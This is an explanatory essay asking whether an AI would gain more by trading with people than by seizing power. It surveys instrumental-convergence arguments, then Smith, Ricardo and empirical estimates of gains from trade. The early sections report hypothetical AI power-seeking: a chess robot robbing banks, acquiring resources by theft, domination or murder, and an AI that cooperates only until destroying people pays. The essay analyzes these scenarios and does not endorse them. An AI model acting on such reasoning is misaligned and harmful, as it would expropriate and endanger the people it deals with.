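# Specialization and Trade Versus Accumulating Power: Whether an AI Would Gain More by Trading

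## The case for trading instead of gathering power

Specializing means concentrating on one kind of work and trading for everything else. Economists have held since the eighteenth century that people, firms and countries grow richer this way than by providing for themselves. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the founding text of modern economics, by arguing that the greatest improvements in labor's productivity came from the division of labor. This means splitting production into tasks for different workers, firms or machines. Four decades later, David Ricardo showed that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at making everything.

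In the much younger literature on the risks of artificial intelligence, by contrast, writers argue that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather money, computing hardware, energy and control. Many of them infer that a sufficiently capable AI would take these things from people instead of paying for them.

Both ideas bear on the continuing dispute over how an AI would deal with people far less capable than itself. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, collects several versions of the hope that trade or law will keep the relationship good for both sides. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that well-paid work may remain for most people because the total amount of AI is limited. The economist Robin Hanson relies on laws that all parties accept. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would give AIs rights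 to make contracts and own property, so that people and AIs can trade repeatedly, but they exclude the most capable AIs from their argument because those may need nothing from people. Mohseni argues that such hopes fail for an AI that does not care about people, once it no longer depends on what they supply and they can no longer seriously harm it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful, based on models in which an AI chooses between trade and theft.

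### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal only as a means. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early statement of the idea, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrated it with a robot whose one goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot develops the subgoals of getting computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against crime, so Omohundro concludes that it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks.

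If other parties hold the resources, he adds, such a system will be motivated to get them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Every item after trade is a way to expropriate, which means to take another party's property or output without its consent, by force, fraud or law. A burglar expropriates, and so does a landlord who invents damage to keep a tenant's deposit.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the usual wording of the thesis that some things raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also claimed that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can count on an intelligent AI to want what people want. He argued that an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into faster computers, backup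 systems or defenses, all of which help with nearly any goal. Even an agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that there were 32. Once an agent can build a self-reproducing space probe, a single successful launch would bring in far more resources than one planet has.

Bostrom attached conditions to this. An agent without an easy way of acquiring resources may not find it worthwhile to pursue more. He thought nobody yet fully understood how rivals of similar power complicate the calculation. He also noted that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own, since others can supply it.

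Neither writer emphasized the word "power". Tarsney (2025) recounts in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* how later authors grouped the various subgoals under that word, and then defines it precisely. In this definition, an agent making a choice has a range of prospects it could bring about, each a set of probabilities over final outcomes. One position confers more power than another if it offers every prospect the other offers and others as well. For example, a hundred dollars in cash confers more power than a hundred-dollar shoe voucher, because the cash can buy the shoes or something else.

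Tarsney then considers an agent whose goal is drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance, and proves that it is more likely to choose the more powerful of two such positions. If the larger range extends the smaller in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending an agent's range in every direction. General-purpose power means the resources and capabilities that serve almost any goal, including legal control and force. A household's savings are an example, since they can pay for a roof repair, a lawyer or a train ticket. But most real choices close off some possibilities as they open others. Nobody can rank law school against medical school on this scale without knowing what the student wants. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the thesis but expects it to predict rather little, except about agents with a good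 chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Most of the argument is about whether an AI that would benefit from power would actually pursue it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reasoned that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that showing power would help an agent falls far short of showing that the agent will pursue it, and even further short of showing that it will do so until humanity has permanently lost control. He wants money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that a forecast of catastrophe must show that an AI would care so little about the consequences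 that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity.

Carlsmith has since tightened this reasoning in a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, where he concedes that his earlier work left the idea too amorphous. He now argues that some incentive to seek power is not enough. The AI's best plan for seizing power has to beat its best plan for staying within bounds, given the chance of failure, the consequences of failure, and what the AI would have to do along the way. One of his examples is an employee deciding whether to hack into her company's payment system. She has to weigh what she could steal against what she could earn honestly, and the case for trade is essentially a claim about how much an AI could earn honestly.

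In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) report that J. Storrs Hall suggested in 2007 that powerful AIs would behave ethically in order to gain from trade, and that Mark Waser held in 2008 that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent subgoals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply with a model that divides the universe into regions. An agent can take resources from one region and use them to make more actions possible in others. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in one region, extracting resources there yields more than it uses up, and those resources would let the agent do better in the regions it cares about. Then every optimal plan includes extracting something from the region it is indifferent to. In a toy version, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit for a unit of energy and use that energy to switch a bit it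 cares about from 0 to 1. As long as enough bits elsewhere start at 0, it burns all or all but one of the bits in the region it is indifferent to.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade only as long as trading brings in more than taking the same resources by force or other means. Hall and Waser can accept this. The rule holds for any maximizing agent, and it leaves open how much the agent would gain by trading, how much it would gain by taking, and how much it would use up or lose in the process of taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model treats the people in a region as part of the landscape rather than as agents who bargain, hide their goods or fight back, so an estimate of those losses has to come from outside the model.

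### What a specialist gains

Economists' argument for trade starts from the scarcity of time. Opportunity cost is what a party gives up by using its time or resources for one thing instead of the best alternative. Suppose a plumber can earn $90 an hour and would need ten hours to paint her own apartment. Painting it herself would cost her $900 in lost earnings. If a painter charges $500, she comes out $400 ahead by hiring him and spending those ten hours on plumbing, even if she is the faster painter. An AI also has opportunity costs as long as its hardware is limited, because a processor busy with one task is not available for another.

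The opposite of the plumber's arrangement is autarky, or life without trade. A family that grows its own food, sews its own clothes and generates its own electricity comes close. A party's gains from trade are how much better off it is than it would be under autarky. Part of the gain comes from skills people develop by specializing. Smith thought the difference between a philosopher and a street porter came less from nature than from habit, custom and education. The two were perhaps much alike until the age of six or eight, and their talents diverged after they took up different occupations.

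### Specializing and accumulating go together

A specialist can also accumulate power. A plumber who hires a painter ends the year with more money than one who does his own painting, and money is general-purpose power. Smith observed that once the division of labor has taken hold, a person's own work supplies only a very small part of what he wants, and he is rich or poor according to how much of other people's labor he can afford to buy. "Wealth, as Mr Hobbes says, is power," Smith wrote, but he added that a great fortune directly brings the power to purchase and does not necessarily bring political power, civil or military.

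Accumulation also has to come before specialization. In Smith's example, a weaver cannot weave full-time unless somebody has already stored enough to feed him and supply his tools and materials until he has finished and sold the cloth. A summary of this part of the book by Panmure House, Smith's former home in Edinburgh, describes a cycle in which reinvested capital allows more specialization, which yields a larger surplus, which becomes more capital.

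Omohundro's chess robot fits the same pattern. It wants money to buy books and hire tutors. If it earned that money by playing exhibition matches, it would be a specialist trading its one skill for everything else, while still acquiring resources as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. An observer who saw only its growing bank balance could not tell whether it had earned the money through trade or stolen it.

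An AI has three choices to make. It can buy an input or make it, for instance by renting computing time or building a data center. It can pay for what others own or seize it. It can rely on suppliers and customers who might one day refuse to deal with it, or acquire the means to overpower them or hold out without them. Making one of these choices does not settle the others. A manufacturer that makes every part itself may never steal anything, and a country that imports most of its food may keep a large army.

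### The argument in six premises

The case for trade, set out so that each step can fail separately, runs as follows.

1. Specializing raises output, if the market is large enough.
2. Even a party that is better at everything gains by trading.
3. An AI cannot get the same gains from its own copies.
4. People have something worth buying.
5. Trading yields more than taking.
6. Depending on partners is safe enough.

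Therefore an AI does better by specializing and trading with people than by accumulating power.

"Does better" here means better by the AI's own goals, whatever they are. An AI that cared about people would have further reasons to treat them well, but the argument doesn't rely on those reasons. "Accumulating power" must mean gaining it by providing for oneself, taking from others and arming, since a successful trader also accumulates money. The premises may hold at one time and fail at another. Bostrom warned that an agent that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal would turn on people as soon as it expected to achieve more by destroying them. Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove it, that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable.

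The premises rest on different kinds of evidence. The evidence for gains from specializing is mostly observation of what happened to output when workshops divided up their tasks, and of whether workers specialize more where there are more customers. The claim that even the more capable party gains from trade rests on a theorem, so the open questions are whether its assumptions fit the case and how large the gains are. Worked examples and the experience of countries that opened or closed their borders to trade can help answer these questions.

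The case of an AI that can copy itself is harder to judge, because no human producer has ever been able to do so. The nearest evidence comes from how firms decide whether to make or buy their inputs, and from what engineers know about giving copies of one AI different training, tools or tasks. Omohundro thought that several copies of a system might achieve more together than one could alone, but that each would still want to preserve itself because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Whether people have something to sell is a question for labor economics, and depends partly on the resources they consume. According to Mohseni, Noah Smith is optimistic but allows that if energy can be turned into computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

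The material on whether trading yields more than taking includes theories of bargaining and conflict, experiments in which people or AI agents can produce, trade or steal, and records of what conquerors got out of the economies they seized. The material on whether it is safe to depend on partners is mostly historical. It includes studies of whether countries that trade fight less, and the record of governments that feared being cut off and tried to do without foreign supplies. In nearly all of that history, both sides were human and neither could do everything the other did, so each application to a far more capable AI needs a further step of reasoning.

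## Division of labor and the size of the market

The premise that specializing raises output, if the market is large enough, goes back to the opening chapters of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. His chief example, in the first chapter, *Of the Division of Labor*, is pin making. One man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, a fourth sharpens it and a fifth grinds the top to take the head. Making the head requires two or three more operations, and even putting the finished pins into paper is a trade by itself. Smith counted about eighteen operations. The editor's notes to Econlib's text trace that number to a French encyclopedia article of 1755, but Smith had also seen a small workshop where ten men shared the work and some of them did two or three operations each.

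The ten pin makers Smith described were poor and had only mediocre machinery. When they worked hard, they could make about twelve pounds of pins a day. At more than 4,000 pins to the pound, that is more than 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone could not have made 20 in a day, and perhaps not even one. By his estimate, dividing the work multiplied each man's output at least 240 times.

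Part of that gain must have come from training and tools, since Smith's lone workman has never learned the trade or how to use its machinery. A trained pin-maker doing all eighteen operations himself would surely have made more than 20 pins a day. Smith's figures for nails give a fairer comparison because each worker makes the whole nail. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones a day. One who often made them alongside other work could make 800 to 1,000. Boys under twenty who had only ever made nails could each make more than 2,300. Moving from part-time to full-time nail-making therefore more than doubled daily output, a large gain but far less than 240-fold.

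Smith gave three reasons for the gain. The first is practiced skill, which the nail-makers illustrate. The second is the time saved by not switching tasks. A country weaver who also farms loses time walking between his loom and his field, and Smith believed that even a man who changes tasks inside one building "saunters a little" before he settles down. The third is the invention of machines, because a worker who thinks about one operation all day is likely to find an easier way of doing it. Early steam engines needed a boy to open and shut a valve as the piston rose and fell. According to Smith, one boy tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the machine so that the engine worked the valve and he could play.

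The economist Allyn Young argued in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928) that this account of invention missed the main point, which is that dividing a complicated process turns it into a series of simple ones, some of them simple enough for a machine. Some work is hard to divide, however. Sowing and reaping happen in different seasons, so nobody can do only one of them all year, and Smith suspected that this was why farming improved more slowly than manufacturing.

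### Why the market sets a limit

The extent of the market, meaning the demand a producer can reach, limits how narrowly that producer can specialize. Smith illustrated this in his third chapter with a nail-maker who makes 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a year of 300 working days. In the remote Scottish Highlands, he could not have sold even one day's output in a year. The area therefore had no nail-makers, and every farmer there had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family. Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, extended the point to firms, which perform a task themselves when there is too little demand for it to support an outside specialist.

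Cheaper transport enlarges the market even if the population stays the same. By Smith's figures, a wagon with two men and eight horses took about six weeks to carry about four tons of goods between London and Edinburgh and return with as much. In the same time, a ship with six or eight men could carry two hundred tons each way, the work of fifty wagons, a hundred men and four hundred horses. An editor of 1805 put the wagon's load at eight tons, in which case the ship would do the work of twenty-five wagons. Smith concluded that trades begin to subdivide on coasts and navigable rivers, and that this subdivision often spreads inland much later.

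Modern economists often explain the gain from specializing by the investment that learning requires. Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, treated a skill as an investment with a fixed cost. Learning to lay bricks takes as long for someone who will build one wall as for someone who will build a thousand, so the return on the skill is proportional to its use. Two people with identical talents can therefore gain by learning different skills and trading.

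Suppose two neighbors each have 100 hours, and baking and brewing each take 20 hours to learn. A neighbor who learns both has 60 productive hours and can spend 30 on bread and 30 on beer. If one learns only to bake and the other only to brew, each has 80 productive hours, a third more. They swap half of what they make, and each ends up with 40 hours' worth of bread and 40 of beer.

The extra third is a gain only if someone uses all of the output. If the brewer will take only 20 hours' worth of bread, the baker gets 20 hours' worth of beer in return, which is less than he could have brewed himself, and he is left with more bread than his household can eat. He needs to sell at least 30 hours' worth to match what he had as a generalist.

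The gain from specializing also depends on how long the skills take to learn relative to the time available. With 1,000 hours instead of 100, the generalist has 960 productive hours and the specialist 980, a difference of only 2 percent. Learning time is therefore a strong reason to specialize in surgery but a weak reason to divide up housework. It would be a weaker reason still for an AI that could learn something once and pass it on to every copy of itself.

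### How specializing enlarges the market

Young argued that a market consists of buying power, so area and population alone do not make it large. People can buy only if they produce something to offer in exchange, as a baker uses his spare bread to buy beer. Across the whole economy, the volume of production therefore determines the size of the market. Because specializing raises production, Young restated Smith's theorem as the claim that the division of labor depends in large part on the division of labor.

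Young insisted that this was more than a tautology, because it means that one improvement can make others worthwhile. He noted that it would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, or to equip a factory with specially built lathes, presses and conveyors to turn out a hundred cars. Such equipment pays only when the maker can spread its cost over a large output. When one industry produces more, it has more to trade for other industries' goods, and some of those industries can then sell enough to justify equipment that did not pay before. Their larger output adds to demand elsewhere. Young thought the size of the market might explain why American workers produced more than British ones. He knew of no facts showing that American managers were better, but American firms had a very large home market without internal tariffs.

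The process stalls where buyers want little more of a product however cheap it becomes, or where a natural resource is scarce. It also takes time, because people must learn new trades and accumulate capital. Young doubted that even an industrial dictator with perfect foresight could fit half a century's ordinary progress into a few years.

A billion customers with nothing to offer in exchange would be a small market for an AI with goods or services to sell. The AI would have some reason to want its customers to be productive, since they would pay with what they produce. That reason would disappear if the AI could produce more than they do with the same resources.

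### Coordination costs

Smith's theorem implies that people will specialize as narrowly as demand allows. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, economists at the University of Chicago, disagreed in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992, reprinted 1994). Any large city has many pediatricians, copy editors and translators with much the same skills, competing for the same customers. If demand were the only limit, they could divide their fields more finely until each person had a separate specialty. Becker and Murphy also asked why England's pin-makers, whose pins were cheap to ship, did not combine into one bigger factory and divide the work further.

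Becker and Murphy answer that specialists are hard to coordinate. They count everyone whose work goes into the same product as part of a team, whether or not they share an employer. In a larger team, each member gets a smaller share of the output and has more reason to shirk. More people can hold up the work until they get a better deal, and more messages can get lost. How hard coordination is also depends on whether the members trust each other, courts enforce contracts and laws are stable.

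In their model a team of n equally able people splits a fixed range of tasks evenly, so a larger team means narrower jobs. Each person's net output, y, is the benefit of specializing minus the cost of coordinating:

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

Here H is general knowledge, such as the science a doctor learns before choosing a specialty. The benefit B and the cost C both rise with n. The team is the best size when an additional member would add as much to C as to B. If the market has too few people for a team of that size, the market sets the limit, as Smith argued. Otherwise coordination costs set the limit, and a larger market does not raise it.

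Becker and Murphy also give the equation a specific form:

y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β

A stands for technology and λ for the general level of coordination costs. The exponent γ measures how strongly knowledge raises output, and θ measures how much people gain by spending more time learning each task. The exponent β is larger than θ and sets how fast coordination costs grow. Unlike the baker, these workers choose how long to study. Someone with fewer tasks studies each more deeply, so the gain does not shrink as working time grows.

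Suppose that A·H^γ is 12, θ is one-half, and λ and β are both 1. Each member's net output is 12 times the square root of the team's size, minus the team's size. A team of 4 yields 20 units per person, a team of 36 yields 36, and a team of 100 yields 20. All the workers in a village of 16 should join one team, because the size of the market is the limit there, but the best team has 36 members even in a city of a million. Halving coordination costs raises the best size to 144 and doubles net output per person to 72.

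Greater knowledge also increases specialization, because it makes narrow expertise more valuable. Becker and Murphy report that probably no more than 15 percent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75 percent in the United States by the time they wrote. Most pediatricians still treat all common childhood illnesses, because parents often do not know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several doctors if each treated only one disease. Pediatricians do specialize in diseases that take extensive knowledge to detect and treat, such as childhood cancers.

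The claim that coordination costs limit specialization more often than market size does rests on examples like these, many of which Becker and Murphy admit can be read either way. Two translators who seem interchangeable may differ in quality. People may specialize more in cities because there are more customers, or because specialists who work near each other are easier to coordinate. Even so, their argument adds a condition to the premise. A large market will not make specializing worthwhile if the parties cannot rely on one another or enforce their agreements. Copies of one AI might coordinate more easily with each other than with people.

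### Evidence from lawyers and doctors

Lawyers and doctors make good test cases because they sell mostly to local clients and their specialties are recorded. Garicano and Hubbard (2009), in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, used the 1992 US census of service businesses, in which law offices reported how many of their lawyers worked mainly in each of 13 fields, such as tax or criminal law. Usable responses covered 26,151 offices and 219,033 lawyers, about half of all American lawyers in private practice.

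Clients in Houston need different legal work from clients in a small town, not just more of it, so comparing the two would be misleading. Garicano and Hubbard therefore concentrated on 6,032 offices in small, fairly isolated counties and adjusted for the local mix of industries and employer size. After the adjustment, the share of revenue from individual clients no longer varied with county size, which suggests they were comparing similar kinds of demand.

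Each doubling of a county's employment was associated with a rise of 9.5 percentage points in the share of lawyers who specialized. The share was roughly 27 points higher in a county with about 90,000 jobs than in one with about 12,000. About half of the additional specialization came from lawyers working in single-field firms, which suggests that specialists in different fields need not share an employer. When Garicano and Hubbard included the big cities, the rise per doubling was only about 6 points. Becker and Murphy's model would predict a weaker effect in large markets, but the different mix of work in big cities may also explain the smaller rise.

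In *Physicians' Services and the Division of Labor across Local Markets*, Baumgardner (1988) found that general practitioners in more populous counties performed a narrower range of procedures. Those who worked fewer hours also performed a narrower range, as one would expect if each procedure takes time to learn.

*Market Size and Trade in Medical Services* (Dingel, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2024) studied claims to Medicare, the US government's insurance program for elderly and disabled people, across 306 regions. Doctors in the most populous tenth of regions performed three times as many distinct procedures as doctors in the least populous tenth. The rarer a specialty was nationally, the more its members clustered in large regions. Dingel and colleagues found no sign in the earnings of rare specialties that their members accept lower pay to live in large regions, as they should if they cluster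 there simply because they like city life.

Patients in the most populous regions received only twice as many distinct procedures as those in the least populous, because people in small places travel. One-fifth of all care went to patients from another region. The share was 10 percent for screening colonoscopies and about half for implanting a certain heart pump. A specialist's market can thus extend well beyond the city where she works, much as shipping extended London's market in Smith's account. Among patients who stayed in the smallest regions, 7 percent of specialist care came from the wrong kind of specialist, compared with 5 percent in the largest regions.

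These studies show that specialization rises with the size of the market, but they do not rule out that coordination costs also limit it. A companion paper, *The Division of Labor, Local Markets, and Worker Organization* (Baumgardner 1988), showed in theory that adding local producers increases specialization if they cooperate and may reduce it if they don't. In *Coordination, Switching Costs, and the Division of Labor in General Medicine*, Meltzer and Chung examined why American hospitals increasingly use doctors who treat only inpatients. Their model weighs the cost of coordinating a patient's care between two doctors against the cost to one doctor of switching between office and hospital, as Smith's weaver switched between his loom and his field. They report strong empirical support for the model.

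### What a specialist gives up

Specializing leaves a producer less able to supply itself if trade stops. Suppose the brewer stops trading after 60 of the 100 hours. The baker has 40 hours left and needs 20 of them to learn brewing. He can brew for the remaining 20 only if he bakes nothing more.

The more finely people have divided the work, the worse such a break becomes. The baker can eat his bread, but a man who only sharpens wire has nothing he can use until others have done the rest of the work. Becker and Murphy assume in their model that a team's output is limited by the task on which it produces least. If the only person who can do one task leaves, output falls to zero until somebody else learns it. Smith thought that even a day-laborer's coarse woolen coat required the work of a great many people, including the shepherd, the dyer, the sailors who fetched the dyes and the miners whose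 ore went into the shears. Without them, the laborer could not have made the coat. The Highland farmer was poorer for doing everything himself, but his family's bread, meat and beer did not depend on a distant supplier.

An AI that bought its electricity and replacement chips would be in the laborer's position if its suppliers refused to sell. It might learn their trades much faster than a person could, but it would still have to build a power station and a chip factory. Until those were running, it would have to rely on whatever electricity and chips it had stored.

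## Comparative advantage and how large the gains from trade are

The baker and the brewer started out equally able and gained by dividing the work because each had only one trade to learn. The second premise of the case for trade is about partners of unequal ability, where one is better at everything. David Ricardo gave the standard example in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He supposed that making a certain amount of cloth takes 100 men one year in England and 90 in Portugal, while making a certain amount of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can make them with fewer resources.

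Portugal would still buy English cloth because it gives up less cloth than England does to make the same amount of wine. If we call each of the amounts above one load, the 120 Englishmen who make a load of wine could have made 1.2 loads of cloth instead, while the 80 Portuguese who make a load of wine could have made only about 0.89.

| | Men for one load of cloth | Men for one load of wine | Cloth given up for one load of wine | Wine given up for one load of cloth |
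|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

A party has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make at a lower opportunity cost than the other party. England has a comparative advantage in cloth, even though Portugal makes cloth with fewer men, because England gives up less wine than Portugal does for each load of cloth it makes.

Suppose each country wants one load of cloth and one of wine. Without trade, England needs 220 man-years of labor and Portugal needs 170. If England makes two loads of cloth, Portugal makes two loads of wine, and they swap one for one, England needs 200 man-years and Portugal 160. England saves 20 man-years, or 9 percent of its labor, and Portugal saves 10, or 6 percent.

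The terms of trade are the rate at which one good exchanges for another. Both countries gain if a load of wine sells for more than 0.89 and less than 1.2 loads of cloth. At 0.89, England saves 31 man-years on each load of wine it buys and Portugal saves nothing. At 1.1, England saves 10 and Portugal saves 19. At 1.2, England saves nothing and Portugal saves 28.

The same reasoning works for any two parties and any two goods. If one party must give up more cloth than the other to make a unit of wine, any price between those two amounts benefits both. The argument fails only when the two amounts are equal. If Portugal needed 108 men for its wine instead of 80, it would use 10 percent fewer men than England for each good. Each country would then give up 1.2 loads of cloth to make a load of wine, and no price could benefit both. In the modern version, given in *The Economics of Tariffs* (Ossa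 and Redding, 2026), a country as a whole gains whenever relative prices on the world market differ from those it would have without trade. With thousands of goods, the two sets of relative prices are very unlikely to match exactly. Even if an AI were a thousand times better than people at some tasks and a million times better at others, there would still be prices at which both sides gained.

However, the gain may be tiny. Suppose Portugal becomes ten times as productive and needs only 9 men for a load of cloth and 8 for a load of wine. Opportunity costs don't change, so neither does the range of prices at which both countries gain. But Portugal's 170 men can now make ten loads of each good without trading. If Portugal still buys one load of English cloth for one load of wine, it saves one man-year out of 170, or 0.6 percent. It cannot buy much more, because all 220 Englishmen can make only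 2.2 loads of cloth.

### What Ricardo's argument assumes

Each country in the example owns its labor and may refuse to trade, so England accepts a price only if trading leaves it better off than making both goods itself with its 220 man-years of labor. The theorem does not cover a case in which Portugal could seize England's cloth.

The number of workers on each side is also fixed, and neither workers nor capital move. Ricardo wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better if England's capital and labor moved to Portugal and made both goods there. By his figures, making two loads of each good takes 390 man-years without trade and 360 with it, but only 340 if everyone works in Portugal. He thought that capital stayed in England because its owners felt it was less safe abroad and did not want to live under an unfamiliar government and new laws. An AI might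 have no such reluctance. If land, energy or chips that people own would produce more under its control, it would have reason to want those resources as well as what people make with them. It could buy these resources, but the sellers would then have less to produce with.

Trade must also take less labor than it saves. At a one-for-one exchange rate, Portugal stops gaining if shipping, bargaining and checking the cloth take more than 10 man-years of its labor per load.

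Even when all this holds, a trade can end because one side improves. Suppose English winemakers learn to make a load with 89 men instead of 120. Wine then costs about 0.89 loads of cloth in both countries, and the trade stops although nothing has changed in Portugal. Ricardo noted that after a large enough improvement, England might make all the wine and Portugal all the cloth.

The theorem doesn't determine how the parties divide the gains. If Portugal is so large that it still makes some cloth, competition among its merchants tends to push the price of wine down toward Portugal's cost of 0.89, and most of the gain goes to England. A large party that acts as one can do better for itself. As Ossa and Redding explain, a large country can use a tariff to push down the world price of what it imports, if others don't retaliate. One AI bargaining with many separate people might have similar power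 over the price. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on, and some people usually lose even when their country gains as a whole.

### Japan after 1859

An AI that took people's property would probably lose much of its trade with them, so whether it would gain more by trading than by taking depends partly on how much that trade is worth. Economists can rarely measure the value of trade directly, because almost every country already trades. Japan is the best-known exception. Its rulers closed the country in 1639 and let in only a few Dutch and Chinese ships. An American naval squadron arrived in 1853, Japan signed a treaty in 1858, and its ports opened on July 4, 1859. By 1866, the Western powers had forced Japan to cap its tariffs at 5 percent.

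Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, asked how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–1853, when its economy was closed, to afford what it could have consumed with trade. They took the goods that Japan imported and exported in 1868–1875, scaled the quantities down to allow for economic growth since the early 1850s, and valued them at the closed economy's prices. Those prices reflect what Japan would have given up to make the goods at home. The gain is the value of the imports minus the value of the exports. In Ricardo's example, England imports wine that would take 120 man-years to make at home and exports cloth that takes 100, so the same calculation gives a gain of 20 man-years, compared with the 220 England would need to make both goods itself.

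For Japan, the difference averaged about 0.22 gold ryo (the currency of the time) per person. Nobody recorded Japan's national income in the early 1850s, so Bernhofen and Brown estimated it by projecting forward from one region's figures for 1840 and backward from national figures for around 1880. They concluded that trade would have raised real income by at most 8 to 9 percent.

This is an upper bound because the method assumes that costs stay the same as an industry grows. Costs do stay the same in Ricardo's example, but Japanese farmers might have had to use worse land as they moved into silk and tea. Bernhofen and Brown think the true figure was close to the bound, because costs do not seem to have risen steeply. Japan more than doubled its output of raw silk within ten years, and the price of silk relative to rice almost tripled at first but then settled at about 50 percent above its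 level in the early 1850s. One weakness of the estimate is that nearly two-thirds of the gain comes from woolens and muskets, which Japan did not make, and the prices for these come from records of a handful of Dutch and Chinese shipments.

J. Richard Huber had suggested that opening to trade might have raised Japan's real income by as much as 65 percent. Bernhofen and Brown object that Huber relied on the wages of urban workers and included years in which Japan was already importing Western technology. Later research found that real wages rose modestly at best, and one historian's figures imply that the real wages of urban day laborers fell by half. Cheap foreign cotton may have forced as much as a fifth of the labor force out of making textiles, so many people could have lost while the country gained.

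Two companion studies support the result. Bernhofen and Brown (2004), in *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, found that Japan's pattern of trade fit the theory in every year they examined. Bernhofen and Brown (2012) estimated that Japan would have lost between 6.3 and 7.7 percent of its productive capacity if it had suspended trade. All these figures cover only the gain from reallocating work using the methods Japan already had. Bernhofen and Brown thought the gains that build up over time, such as those from foreign technology, were probably much larger.

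### A formula for the gains

For countries that have never closed their borders, economists have to estimate what autarky would be like. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that a wide class of trade models leads to the same short formula:

gain = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

The gain is the share of real income a country would lose by giving up trade. λ is the share of spending on home goods, which would be 1 without trade. ε is the trade elasticity, taken here as a positive number, and measures how readily buyers replace imports with home goods. If ε is 5, a 1 percent rise in the cost of importing reduces imports by about 5 percent relative to purchases of home goods.

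In 2000, Americans spent 93 percent of their money on domestic goods. With an elasticity of 5, their gains from trade were 1 − 0.93^(1/5), or 1.4 percent of income. With an elasticity of 10, they were 0.7 percent. A small economy that spends 66 percent on domestic goods would lose 1 − 0.66^(1/5), or 8 percent of income, without trade if the elasticity is 5. Using data for 2008 and an elasticity of 5, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, calculated gains of 1.5 percent for Brazil, 1.7 for Japan and 1.8 for the United States, but 8.0 for Ireland and 8.1 for Hungary.

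The American loss is much smaller than the share of spending that goes to imports because people would switch to American-made substitutes that cost more or suited them less well.

### Why the gains may be larger

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare warned that these numbers rest on strong assumptions. The simplest version of the formula treats the economy as a single industry, which implies that a country cut off from foreign oil could replace it with more of an unrelated service, such as haircuts. When they divided the economy into 35 industries, the average gain across the countries they studied rose from 4.4 to 15.3 percent, and Canada's rose from 3.8 to 17.4 percent. Some of that increase comes from an assumption about demand that makes losing a single good completely an infinite loss.

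Countries also import parts and materials. Cheaper imported steel makes domestically made machines cheaper, and cheaper machines reduce the cost of making other things, including steel. If purchased inputs account for a share α of production costs, the exponent in the one-industry formula becomes 1/(ε(1 − α)). With α at one-half, the American gain in 2000 rises from 1.4 to 2.9 percent. In the model with both many industries and traded inputs, the average gain is about 27 percent and the American gain about 8 percent.

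Economists also disagree about the elasticity itself. *Trade Models, Trade Elasticities, and the Gains from Trade* (Simonovska and Waugh, revised April 2026) fits several models to the same data on trade and prices and finds that each implies a different elasticity. *Richer economic models imply much larger welfare gains from international trade* (Horwich 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the more detailed models imply gains about 50 percent larger. One of them gives an elasticity of 3.37 for 2017. Using that figure instead of 5 in the simple formula raises the American gain from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

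The highest recent estimates come from *Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?* by Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues (2024, revised February 2026). In their models, firms pay a one-time cost to enter a foreign market, so trade takes years to adjust. Most researchers infer the elasticity from how trade responds to tariffs. But a tariff takes part of exporters' revenue, which drives some of them out of the market in the long run. Boehm and colleagues argue that economists who use the standard formula attribute too much of the resulting fall in trade to how easily buyers can replace imports.

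Boehm and colleagues estimate that trade raises American consumption 28.3 percent above its level under autarky, which means the United States would lose about 22 percent of its consumption by giving up trade. The model's dynamics explain only some of the difference from earlier estimates. Boehm and colleagues also use a much lower elasticity, which gives a loss of about 9.5 percent even in the standard formula. Their result is also highly sensitive to the assumption that, before the number of exporters adjusts, a 1 percent tariff reduces trade by 1.25 percent. As that figure falls toward 1, the gains in their formula grow without limit.

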